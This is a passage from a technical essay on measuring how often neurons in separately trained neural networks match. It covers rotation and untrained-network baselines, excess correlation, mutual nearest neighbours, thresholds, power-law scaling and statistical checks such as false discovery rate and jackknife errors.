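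A real layer's directions are not equally strong, and a few strong ones can dominate every mixture. Correlation ignores each neuron's scale, but a sum of neurons does not. Suppose one neuron supplies a share $p$ of a layer's total variance, and many small uncorrelated neurons supply the rest. Among 4,096 mixtures, the largest weight on that neuron is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above zero. An exact copy of the neuron in another network would then have these baseline scores:

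| Share of the layer's variance | 0.02% (average) | 1% | 2.5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation with a random mixture | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

A neuron's scale is partly arbitrary, as the first section showed, so its baseline is partly arbitrary too. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before mixing them would remove the dependence on scale, but the formula in the GPT-2 study applies the random matrix without this step.

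A few tokens with extreme activations can have the same effect as a few strong neurons. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) therefore dropped the first token of each sentence, and the last when it was punctuation or a special token. In most of their models, these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and had inflated the results.

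Each random matrix gives a slightly different baseline. The best score varies from one draw to the next by about 0.004 for a layer with 4,096 equally strong directions, and by about 0.03 for one with 100. One draw is enough to estimate the average over a whole network, but not always enough to judge a neuron close to the threshold.

### A test with true rotations and new inputs

De Varda and colleagues used exact rotations in a study of the residual streams of twelve language models from six families. The architecture gives little reason to expect special axes in the residual stream. For each position in one model's residual stream, they used 60% of a set of 627 sentences to find the position in another model's with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They then measured that pair's correlation on held-out sentences.

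Choosing each neuron's partner on one set of sentences and scoring the pair on another removes the upward bias from picking the best of many candidates. If all 768 candidates were unrelated to the neuron, the best would score about 0.2 on the roughly 376 sentences used to choose it, but would average 0 on new sentences.

With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average held-out correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, 0.021, but the original axes scored higher in all twelve pairs of models. Luck in choosing partners can't explain the 0.25, so the responses of random mixtures of units in one model must be substantially correlated with those of single units in another, as one would expect if a few strong directions dominate the residual stream.

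One of the twelve pairs was two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds. This pair had the highest score, 0.30 with the original axes, but its score dropped about as much after rotation as the other pairs' scores did. Most of its extra similarity must therefore lie in the overall arrangement of the activations, not in the individual axes. Without the baseline, the higher score would have looked like better-matched units.

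An average difference of 0.02 could arise because all units have a slight advantage over random mixtures, or because one unit in 25 has an advantage of 0.5 and the others have none. Neuron matching is usually a search for units with large advantages, so it needs a baseline for each neuron as well as one for the average.

### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues combined the best correlation and the rotation baseline into a single score, the excess correlation. For neuron $i$ of the reference network and a set $M$ of other networks, it is

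$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_{j}\,\rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_{k}\,\bar{\rho}^{m}_{ik}\Big).$$

Here $\rho^{m}_{ij}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar{\rho}^{m}_{ik}$ is its correlation with random mixture $k$ of that network's neurons. Suppose a neuron's best correlations with the real neurons of four other networks are 0.85, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.81, and its best correlations with the mixtures are 0.21, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.21. The differences are 0.64, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, and their mean, the excess correlation, is 0.61. A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and about 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium qualified.

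The average can hide a missing match, since a neuron with an excess of 0.8 in three networks and 0 in the fourth averages 0.6 and passes. Such large gaps seem uncommon in GPT-2 medium. For universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the best correlations in the four networks differed by 0.105 on average. Nandan and colleagues kept the same baseline but computed the excess separately for each pair of models, so in their study a neuron can be universal with respect to one model and not another.

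Subtraction also treats very different matches as equal.

| | Best real neuron | Best random mixture | Excess | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Neurons 1 and 2 both have an excess of 0.50, although neuron 1 has a near-copy in the other network and neuron 2 has a partner that shares about half its variance under the simple model used earlier to interpret correlations. Neuron 3 has an exact copy but a lower excess than either. Correlations cannot be above 1, so a neuron with a baseline of 0.5 or more can never have an excess above 0.5, however good its match.

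The baseline hardly matters in a layer with 4,096 equally strong directions, where it is about 0.07 and the threshold amounts to a raw correlation of 0.57. In a layer that varies along fewer than about 80 directions, few neurons could pass. Two layers with equally good matches can therefore have different matching fractions because one has more varied activations. Neurons that supply more than about 2.5% of their layer's variance can't pass, so the excluded neurons are not a random sample.

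The last column of the table shows an alternative, the excess divided by the largest excess possible, which is 1 minus the baseline. It ranks the exact copy first and the near-copy second, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 1. For instance, a score of 0.985 against a baseline of 0.97 would count as half of the possible gain. A simpler solution is to require both a minimum raw correlation and a minimum margin over the baseline, and to report how many neurons fail each condition.

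### Mutual nearest neighbours in noise

The mutual nearest neighbour rule needs a baseline of its own, because it counts pairs without regard to their scores. Suppose each network has $n$ neurons and the score matrix contains nothing but independent random numbers. A pair is mutual if its score is the highest among the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column. Each of these entries is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is $1/(2n-1)$. There are $n^2$ entries, so the expected number of mutual pairs is

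$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}.$$

If the similarity scores were pure noise, two networks with $n_A$ and $n_B$ neurons would still have an expected $n_A n_B/(n_A+n_B-1)$ mutual pairs, in which each neuron is the other's best match. When both networks have $n$ neurons, this equals $n^2/(2n-1)$. For $n = 2$, it gives 4/3, because the largest of the four scores always belongs to a mutual pair and the diagonally opposite score belongs to another one third of the time. For large $n$, about 50% of neurons would be matched by chance, which is about 2,048 pairs for two layers of 4,096 neurons and 49,152 pairs for two networks of 98,304 neurons.

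Dravid and colleagues ran the shuffled-input baseline on models with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Independent noise would have given roughly 20,000 to 1 million matched pairs. Using three random orders at each model size, they found only about 20 to 100 pairs in each comparison. The number did not rise steadily with model size, although it does for aligned inputs.

The likely reason, which is an inference, is that the scores in a shuffled matrix are far from independent. Neurons in the same network are correlated with one another, and shuffling the whole network together keeps those correlations. If a single pattern dominates the activations of each network, each score is roughly the product of two numbers, one for how strongly the first neuron follows its network's pattern and one for how strongly the second follows its own. With strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in network A and 0.3,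 0.5 and 0.9 in network B, and leaving out a common factor for the chance overlap of the two patterns, the scores would be:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| A2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| A3 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Every neuron in A scores highest with B3, and every neuron in B scores highest with A3, so A3 and B3 are the only mutual pair. With a million neurons in each network, there would still be only one mutual pair, or two if some neurons followed the dominant pattern in reverse. A few dozen dominant patterns would allow more pairs, but these would include far fewer than half the neurons.

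Rarely firing neurons could have the same effect. They reach much higher chance correlations than other neurons do, as in the example with 10 firings. A few of them could be the best partners for a large share of the other network's neurons, but each can belong to only one mutual pair. A further shuffle that gives each neuron in both networks its own random order would help to tell the two explanations apart, because it would remove the correlations inside each network and leave only the rare firings. The number of mutual pairs should then rise towards half the neurons if those correlations were the cause, and stay low if the rare firings were.

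The result supports Dravid and colleagues' conclusion that the growth in the number of matches with model size depends on both models responding to the same inputs. But 20 to 100 is not a good estimate of the number of false matches in the real data, because shuffling removes weak shared responses along with strong ones. With aligned inputs, two neurons can be mutual nearest neighbours because of a weak response that both share with many others, such as slightly higher activity on code. Counting the mutual pairs between one model's real neurons and random mixtures of the other's would be a stricter test of whether the neurons themselves correspond.

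### Untrained networks

Two networks with random weights have learned nothing, so any matches between them must come from the architecture, the inputs or the matching procedure. Dravid and colleagues gave each of their language and vision architectures its usual random starting weights, using three seeds, and ran the full matching procedure. They found very few matches, and the number showed no trend with model size. This indicates that the larger number of candidates for each neuron in a larger model doesn't by itself produce more matches.

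Brown and colleagues got a less reassuring result with image classifiers. They trained ResNet20 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, up to 32 times the standard width, and paired the neurons of two networks one to one. The average correlation of the pairs hardly changed with width. At every width except the narrowest, two untrained networks had a higher average correlation than two trained ones. They take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of single neurons.

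The rotation formula may explain why untrained networks match so well. A random filter responds mostly to whatever varies most in the photographs, such as overall brightness and broad patches of colour. If the activations vary along only about 10 strong directions and a layer has 512 channels, a random channel's correlation with its best partner in the other network would be about 0.8 even without training. Training would then lower the average by making the channels more varied. This explanation is untested for these networks, but it would also account for the matches that Wang and colleagues found between untrained networks.

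The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A one-to-one assignment includes every neuron, so its average correlation can fall during training even as a minority of neurons become excellent matches. Mutual nearest neighbours are a more selective group. In a low-dimensional layer, there may be few mutual pairs even when every neuron has a highly correlated partner, because many neurons share the same best partner. An untrained baseline is therefore informative only if it uses the same pairing rule and summary statistic as the study.

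Using both rotated axes and untrained networks as baselines separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. de Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia model through 29 training checkpoints, comparing two seeds at each size and measuring how much the original axes beat rotated ones. Before training, the advantage averaged 0.003, which was not significantly different from 0. By the end, it was 0.014, and it had grown at all five sizes. The largest increase came after roughly 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The architecture alone can't explain this growth. Without the rotated baseline, the raw scores would not have distinguished better-aligned axes from greater similarity overall.

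### What each baseline keeps and removes

A baseline is valid only if it repeats the real search exactly, with the same layers, pairing rule and number of candidates. The noise calculation is the exception because it is a formula for the pairing rule alone.

| Baseline | Preserves | Destroys | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | The number of neurons and the pairing rule | All recorded activations | The pairing rule alone produces the matches |
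| Shuffled inputs | Each neuron's range of activations, and the correlations inside each network | The link between the two networks' inputs, and the persistence of activations along the text | The two networks' responses are unrelated |
| Rotation | The shared inputs, and the distances between inputs within each layer (approximately, for a matrix of random normal numbers) | The individual axes, and with them the sparse firing of single neurons | Neuron axes match no better than random axes |
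| Untrained networks | The architecture, the inputs and the number of candidates | Everything the networks learned | Architecture and inputs alone produce the matches |

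## How thresholds, counting rules and model size change the matching fraction

The table shows how the main published matching fractions were computed. Every method listed uses Pearson correlation as the score and allows several neurons to share a partner.

| Networks | Inputs | Candidate partners | Condition for a match | Matching fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2015 | 50,000 photographs | Same layer of one other network | Correlation above 0.5, no baseline | conv1 83%, conv2 63%, conv3 37%, conv4 8%, conv5 25% |
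| GPT-2 medium, 2024 | 100 million tokens | All layers of four other seeds | Excess above 0.5, averaged over the four | 1.27% (1,253 of 98,304) |
| GPT-2 small, 2024 | 100 million tokens | All layers of four other seeds | Excess above 0.5, averaged over the four | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M, 2024 | 100 million tokens | All layers of four other seeds | Excess above 0.5, averaged over the four | 1.26% |
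| GPT-2 small, 2025, after 300,000 training steps | 5 million tokens | All layers of four other seeds | Excess above the threshold, one pair of networks at a time, then the four percentages averaged | 11.33% at 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5, 2.41% at 0.6 |

The AlexNet figures are calculated from Li and colleagues, who reported the share of units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5, from 17% in conv1 up to 92% in conv4. We subtracted these shares from 100%. The 2024 figures are from Gurnee and colleagues, and the 2025 figures are from Nandan and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues report 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, but 1,253 of 98,304 is 1.27%.

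### Why 83% and 1% are not comparable

Li and colleagues applied the 0.5 threshold to the raw correlation. The GPT-2 studies applied it to the excess over the baseline, so a GPT-2 neuron needs a raw correlation of 0.5 plus its baseline to match. If the baseline were not subtracted, at least 1.27% of GPT-2 medium's neurons would match, and possibly many more.

The baseline would make a large difference in AlexNet's first layer, which has only 96 channels. Even if the channels varied equally in 96 directions, the best of 96 random mixtures would correlate at about 0.25 with a copy of one channel. A channel would then need a raw correlation of roughly 0.7 or more to exceed the baseline by 0.5. The average best correlation in conv1 is 0.70, so a large part of the 83% would probably fail this test. Photographs vary mostly along a few strong directions, which would raise the baseline further.

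The AlexNet fractions are also for single layers, whereas the GPT-2 fractions are for whole networks. Across the five AlexNet layers, about 478 of 1,376 units match, or 35%. The plain average of the layer percentages is 43%, because it gives conv1's 96 channels as much weight as conv4's 384.

A one-to-one rule would lower the AlexNet fractions by an unknown amount. Li and colleagues ran both semi-matching and one-to-one assignment on the same networks, but published the fractions above 0.5 only for semi-matching, which gives each unit its best partner. Their notebook gives enough data to bound the one-to-one fraction for conv1, if it covers the same pair of networks. About 80 of the 96 units have a partner above 0.5, and 26 units get a different partner under the assignment. Even if all 26 passed with their best partner and failed with their assigned one, 54 units would still match, so the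 fraction lies between about 56% and 83%.

### Moving the threshold

Nandan and colleagues applied three thresholds at three points in the training of GPT-2 small.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the matching fraction, and raising it to 0.6 more than halves it. At 300,000 steps, about 4,180 of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons match at a threshold of 0.4, about 2,100 at 0.5 and about 890 at 0.6.

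A threshold is easy to justify when few neurons score close to it. Here the scores thin out gradually, with 5.6% of neurons between 0.4 and 0.5, 3.3% between 0.5 and 0.6, and 2.4% above 0.6. By interpolation, moving the threshold by 0.01 near 0.5 changes the matching fraction by about 0.44 percentage points, or 160 neurons. A baseline 0.02 too high or too low would change the matching fraction from 5.7% to about 4.9% or 6.7%.

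Comparisons between networks are less sensitive to the choice of threshold, as long as it is the same for each network. Between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, the matching fraction rose by a factor of 1.18 at the lowest threshold and 1.20 at the other two. The threshold therefore affects the estimate that 5% of neurons match, but not the conclusion that matching neurons become more common during training. A plot of the fraction against the threshold would let readers choose their own threshold.

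### Combining several comparison networks

A study that compares its reference network with several others also needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose a neuron's excess correlations with four other networks are 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Value | Does the neuron match? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four | 0.475 | No |
| Median of the four | 0.55 | Yes |
| Best of the four | 0.7 | Yes |
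| Worst of the four | 0.1 | No |
| Each pair separately | 2 of 4 pass | Counts as half a match |

The pairwise average of 5.71% from Nandan and colleagues does not determine the fractions under the other rules. If the same neurons passed in every pair, the best-of-four and worst-of-four rules would also give 5.71%. If no neuron passed in more than one pair, the best-of-four rule would give 22.8% and the worst-of-four rule zero.

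Adding networks can only raise a best-of-all fraction and can only lower a worst-of-all fraction, so either should be reported with the number of networks. Fractions based on the mean or the pairwise rule do not systematically rise or fall as networks are added.

Dravid and colleagues used a form of the worst-of-all rule to compare three families of models. They took one model as the shared reference, for example a Pythia model compared with an OPT and a GPT-2 model, and kept only its neurons that had a mutual nearest neighbour in both of the others. The partners in the OPT and GPT-2 models didn't have to match each other.

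### Two fractions for the same GPT-2 small

At a threshold of 0.5, the matching fraction for GPT-2 small is 5.71% in the 2025 study and 4.16% in the 2024 study. Both studies used the same five models from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the same reference model and the same kind of baseline, but they differ in at least four ways.

- The 2025 sample was 20 times smaller, which makes the correlations noisier.
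- Only Gurnee and colleagues mention excluding tokens such as the opening one. Its extreme activations can raise both a neuron's best correlation and its baseline, so the effect on the excess could go either way.
- Nandan and colleagues used models three quarters of the way through training, and Gurnee and colleagues presumably used the finished ones. The fraction rose during training, so this difference should have made the 2024 figure the higher one.
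- Nandan and colleagues counted pairs separately, and Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess first.

Averaging across pairs probably explains only a small part of the gap. More neurons score just below 0.5 than just above it, so random differences between pairs lift more neurons over the threshold than they push under it. The best correlations of GPT-2 medium's universal neurons have an average range of 0.105 across pairs. If the excesses in GPT-2 small vary as much, their standard deviation is about 0.05, and counting pairs separately would raise the fraction from 4.16% to about 4.5%.

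On the 2025 curve, the fraction falls to 4.16% at a threshold of about 0.54, so a shift of less than 0.04 in the excess would be enough to explain the rest of the gap. Of the remaining differences in recipe, either the smaller sample or the included tokens might cause that shift. Applying both recipes to one finished model would show which of them matters.

### Size and family in the seed comparisons

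Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find a much higher fraction of universal neurons in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 small has about 1,530 universal neurons out of 36,864, and GPT-2 medium has 1,253 out of 98,304. The larger model has fewer universal neurons, so the larger denominator alone doesn't explain the lower fraction.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" suggests that universal neurons may become scarcer in larger models, citing a finding that larger models have fewer neurons that a language model can explain well. But Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small, and only 1.26% of them (about 460) are universal. Its distributions of best correlations, baselines and excesses are almost identical to GPT-2 medium's.

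Size alone therefore can't explain the three figures. Pythia-160M also differs from both GPT-2 models in its training text (the Pile instead of web pages), its position encoding, and its lack of dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training. GPT-2 small differs from the other two models in that more of its neurons have nearly the same weights as another neuron in the model. Under a rule that lets neurons share partners, every near-copy of a matching neuron adds to the fraction. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open until someone trains larger models from several seeds.

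### Matches grow more slowly than neurons

Dravid and colleagues studied size over a much wider range, from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons in language models and from 40,000 to 600,000 in vision models. They paired models of similar size from different families, counted mutual nearest neighbours and fitted the power law

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of matches, $x$ is the average neuron count of the two models, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families, in language and in vision. The fraction is the count divided by $x$, so it changes as $x^{\alpha-1}$ and falls as models grow.

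| Exponent | Matches with 10 times the neurons | Fraction with 10 times the neurons | Matches with 50 times the neurons | Fraction with 50 times the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | 32% of what it was | × 7.1 | 14% of what it was |
| 0.6 | × 4.0 | 40% of what it was | × 10.5 | 21% of what it was |
| 0.7 | × 5.0 | 50% of what it was | × 15.5 | 31% of what it was |

If the number of matching neurons grew as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, and 5% matched in a model with 40,000 neurons, then about 2% would match at 400,000 neurons and 1% at 2 million. The number of matching neurons would rise from 2,000 in the smallest model to about 21,000 in the largest.

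The fitted lines account for about 99% of the variation in the logarithms of the counts ($R^2 \approx 0.99$). High values are easy to get here, because any steadily rising set of counts looks fairly straight on logarithmic axes. Four of the ten curves have only three points, and the longest has six. With three evenly spaced points over a tenfold range of sizes, a 20% error in the last count changes the exponent by 0.08. The curves also share models, so they aren't independent of each other. Stronger evidence comes from language and vision models, which gave similar exponents despite having quite different training objectives.

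DINOv3, a family of image models, didn't follow the pattern. When Dravid and colleagues matched its models with diffusion models, the number of matches didn't rise steadily with size, although it did for the older DINOv2. They suspect that an extra constraint in DINOv3's training, which pushes its internal representations towards statistics from earlier in training, changes how features are distributed over neurons. The power law may therefore depend on the training method as well as on size.

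The GPT-2 seed comparisons don't follow the power law for mutual nearest neighbours across model families either. An exponent of 0.6 would give GPT-2 medium 1.8 times as many matches as GPT-2 small, but it has only 0.82 times as many. The two studies measured different things, since strong matches need a minimum score and mutual nearest neighbours don't, and the seed comparison covers only two model sizes. Still, the power law may not hold for strong matches between seeds.

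### A capacity model for the power law

To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues model features as competing for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance, with $r = 1$ the most important, and assume that importance falls as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. Each feature has an isolation $s_r$, the variance it contributes to its most dedicated neuron divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. This is the $s$ in the earlier formula for shared components, so if a feature has isolation $s$ in each of two networks, its neurons correlate at $s/(1+s)$.

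A network of $N$ neurons chooses the isolations that solve

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $w_r$ is the importance of feature $r$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns. If the signals are normally distributed, reading a feature from its neuron leaves a share $1/(1+s_r)$ of the feature's variance unknown, so purifying an already clean neuron gains little. The budget grows with $N$ because the total variance of the activations does, while each neuron has a fixed minimum of noise.

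The solution takes four steps.

1. At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, or moving budget between features would help. The value of extra isolation is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, so $1+s_r$ must be proportional to $r^{-\beta}$.
2. Let $r_0$ be the rank at which the isolation reaches zero. Then $s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta} - 1$ up to that rank, and all less important features stay mixed together.
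3. The total isolation up to rank $r_0$ grows in proportion to $r_0^{\beta}$. Setting it equal to $\kappa N$ makes $r_0$ proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$.
4. A feature yields a matching neuron if its isolation is at least some threshold $\tau$ greater than 1. The number of such features is $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, which is also proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$.

The power law's exponent is therefore $1/\beta$, so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4. For $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, replacing the sum over features with an integral gives $(r_0 - 1)^2 = N$. The table uses this formula with $\tau = 1$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

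| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features with any isolation | 101 | 1,001 |
| Matching neurons | 71 | 708 |
| Matching fraction | 0.71% | 0.07% |
| Correlation for the feature ranked 50 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| Correlation for the feature ranked 500 | no neuron of its own | 0.75 |

The larger network has ten times as many matching neurons. Those with counterparts in the smaller network come closer to representing a single feature, and the additional ones represent less important features. Dravid and colleagues found that matched neurons look more selective in larger models, while unmatched neurons do not.

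They also simulated pairs of networks with 1,024 to 131,072 neurons and recovered exponents close to $1/\beta$ with mutual nearest neighbours. The simulation built the predicted isolations into the artificial neurons, so it confirms only that the matching procedure can detect such a pattern, not that trained networks allocate their neurons this way. The exponent is not a test either, because nobody has measured $\beta$ separately and every exponent below 1 corresponds to some $\beta$.

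The sublinear growth depends on a questionable property of the solution, that the most important feature's isolation grows in proportion to $N$. With an exponent of 0.5 or 0.6, this one feature uses roughly half of the budget in a large network, so its neuron would account for a large fixed share of all the activation variance, however many neurons the network had. If isolation instead had a fixed ceiling, the spare budget would go to less important features, and the total isolation would grow in proportion to $r_0$ instead of $r_0^{\beta}$. The number of matching neurons would then grow in proportion to $N$, and the matching fraction would stay constant.

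### Changing the strictness of the rule

In the capacity model, a looser matching rule corresponds to a lower $\tau$, which multiplies the number of matches by the same factor at every model size and does not change the exponent. This agrees with the earlier top-$k$ test, in which the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1. The exponent is therefore more comparable between studies than the matching fraction, which depends on $k$ at every size.

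The same formula underestimates how quickly matches disappear in GPT-2 small as the threshold rises. A correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to $1 + s = 1/(1-\rho)$, so the number of neurons that correlate above $\rho$ should be proportional to $(1-\rho)^{1/\beta}$. With an exponent of 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 should remove 13% of the matches, but the same change in the excess threshold removed 58% in GPT-2 small. Even if a baseline of 0.3 turned those thresholds into raw correlations of 0.8 and 0.9, the formula would remove only 34%. The capacity model seems to predict too many near-perfect matches and too few mediocre ones, at least between seeds of GPT-2 small. Near-duplicate neurons may account for some of the discrepancy, because the model gives each isolated feature only one neuron.

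### What the fraction means when the candidate pool grows

A larger network has more neurons to match and also offers more candidates. Under semi-matching, extra candidates can't lower the fraction above a fixed raw threshold, just as searching all layers instead of nearby ones can't. Under the mutual nearest neighbour rule they can, because a neuron in network A may now be most similar to a new neuron in network B that is itself most similar to a different neuron in A, which leaves the first neuron unmatched.

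Chance matters less than this competition between similar neurons, because under the previous section's formula, increasing the pool from 40,000 to 2 million raises the chance level by only about 17%.

Near-duplicates can lower the mutual fraction even when every neuron has a close match in the other network. Suppose each network has $c$ near-copies of the same neuron, and random differences decide which copies score highest with each other. The formula for noise in the previous section gives an expected $c^2/(2c-1)$ mutual pairs. This means 100% of the copies match when $c=1$, 67% when $c=2$, and 53% when $c=10$.

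More matches are lost if one copy in each network is purer than the others. All the copies in A then score highest with the purest copy in B, and all the copies in B score highest with the purest copy in A, so only one pair is mutual however many copies there are. If larger models used their extra neurons for such copies, the number of mutual pairs would grow more slowly than the number of neurons, even with no change in superposition. The test with larger $k$ makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because a larger $k$ counts some of the copies again. Counting the neurons in the same models whose best partner exceeds the baseline by a fixed margin would test it directly.

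The matching fraction also needs a stated denominator when the networks differ in size. If networks with 100,000 and 200,000 neurons have 4,000 mutual pairs, the fraction is 4% of the smaller network, 2% of the larger and 2.7% of their average. Mutual pairs can include every neuron in the smaller network but at most half of those in the larger.

### Setting the cut-off from a baseline

A study could derive its cut-off from the scores a neuron gets when no real match exists, instead of choosing 0.5. The simplest way is to repeat the baseline many times, for example with a new random mixture of the other network's neurons each time, and record the neuron's best score in each repetition. The cut-off can then be the 99th percentile of these scores, a null quantile that only 1% of them exceed.

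A 1% false-positive rate per neuron is too lenient for a whole network. If none of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons had a real match, about 980 would still pass, which is close to the 1,253 that Gurnee and colleagues found with a much stricter rule. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among the neurons that pass, is more useful.

The usual way to control the false discovery rate is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. Each neuron gets a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a score at least as high as the one observed. The procedure sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with the limit $kq/n$, where $q$ is the chosen false discovery rate. It then accepts every neuron up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. With ten neurons and a rate of 5%, the six smallest p-values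 might be as follows.

| Rank $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| Limit $kq/n$ | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |

If the remaining four p-values are also above their limits, the procedure accepts four neurons. A plain cut-off of 0.05 would accept five. Dividing that cut-off by the number of neurons, to guard against even one false match, would reduce the count to two.

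Applying the procedure to neuron matching takes many random repetitions, because the smallest p-value that $B$ repetitions can produce is $1/(B+1)$. Accepting 1,253 of 98,304 neurons at a target rate of 5% requires p-values of 0.00064 or less, and so about 1,570 repetitions of the full comparison. Pooling the baseline scores of neurons in the same layer with similar firing rates would reduce this number. Neurons in one network are also correlated, and a group of near-duplicates may pass or fail together, which makes the actual share of false matches less predictable. A stricter version of the procedure is valid for any kind of dependence, but it divides the target rate by about 12 for this many neurons.

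Repeating the whole matching procedure with random mixtures in place of the real neurons gives an estimate of the share of false matches and takes less compute. If 1,253 real neurons and 25 random mixtures passed, about 2% of the matches would be false.

With a threshold of 0.5 on the excess, the second run would probably produce almost no matches. As calculated in the previous section, the best score against random mixtures varies by only about 0.004 to 0.03 from one set of mixtures to the next, so an excess of 0.1 would usually be statistically significant. A cut-off based only on significance would accept many neurons that only weakly resemble their partners, and the matching fraction would be far higher than 1%. The threshold of 0.5 is mainly a judgement about how similar two neurons must be to count as the same, which cannot be determined from a baseline.

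A sound matching rule needs both a significance test and a minimum similarity. One way to combine them is to count a neuron as matched only if the lower confidence limit of its excess is above the threshold. For example, a neuron with an excess of 0.52 and a standard error of 0.03, estimated by resampling documents, has a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.47, so it would fail a threshold of 0.5.

### Uncertainty from the choice of seeds

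A published fraction also depends on which networks the researchers trained. GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons all come from one training run and could shift together in another. Treating them as independent samples therefore gives a misleadingly small standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the 1.27% matching fraction.

The four comparisons in Gurnee and colleagues and in Nandan and colleagues all use the same reference network. If that network is unusual, all four comparisons are unusual in the same way. Five networks form ten pairs, and using each network in turn as the reference would show how much the matching fraction depends on the choice of reference.

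Pairs that share a network aren't independent, so the ordinary standard error over pairs is too small. A simple remedy is the jackknife, which leaves out one whole network at a time. Suppose four networks have these matching fractions, each averaged over both directions:

| Pair | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 6.0% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

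The mean matching fraction across the six pairs of networks is 5.2%. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. Leaving out networks 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn changes the mean to 5.00%, 4.87%, 5.13% and 5.80%. The jackknife sums the squared deviations of these four values from their average, multiplies by 3/4 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.62 points. This is more than twice as large because network 4 matches poorly with all the others, and another set of four seeds might contain no such network or two of them.

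The power law also lacks an estimate of how much each point would change with another seed, because Dravid and colleagues matched one released model per family at each size. The ten-seed Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues assembled would supply 45 pairs at each of five sizes. These models have at most 410 million parameters, but they cover the range in which GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium deviate from the power law.

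## Checking that a match is real

A pair of neurons can pass every earlier step and still be a false match, because the score, the pairing and the threshold all rely on the same recorded activations. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding. The first four need only activations and weights, and the later ones change a network while it runs.

### New inputs from the same source

The first check is to score the chosen pairs again on inputs that weren't used to choose them, which catches pairs that scored highest by chance. Suppose neuron A fires 100 times in each half of a text sample, giving each estimated correlation a standard error of about 0.05, and five neurons in the other network each have a true correlation of 0.45 with A.

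| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Second half | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

On the first half of the data, neuron B2 has the best score for neuron A and passes a threshold of 0.5. On the second half, the same pair scores 0.44 and fails. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If the errors are independent, the best of five such estimates is on average 0.06 too high, and the best of 100 is about 0.13 too high, so with 100 candidates A would seem to have a partner at 0.58.

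*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or double dipping. Its example is a study that sorts brain cells by baseline activity and then finds that the quiet ones became more active. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* reports a dispute over the same error in brain imaging, where Vul and colleagues argued that many published correlations were too high because researchers had used the same data to select brain regions and to measure them.

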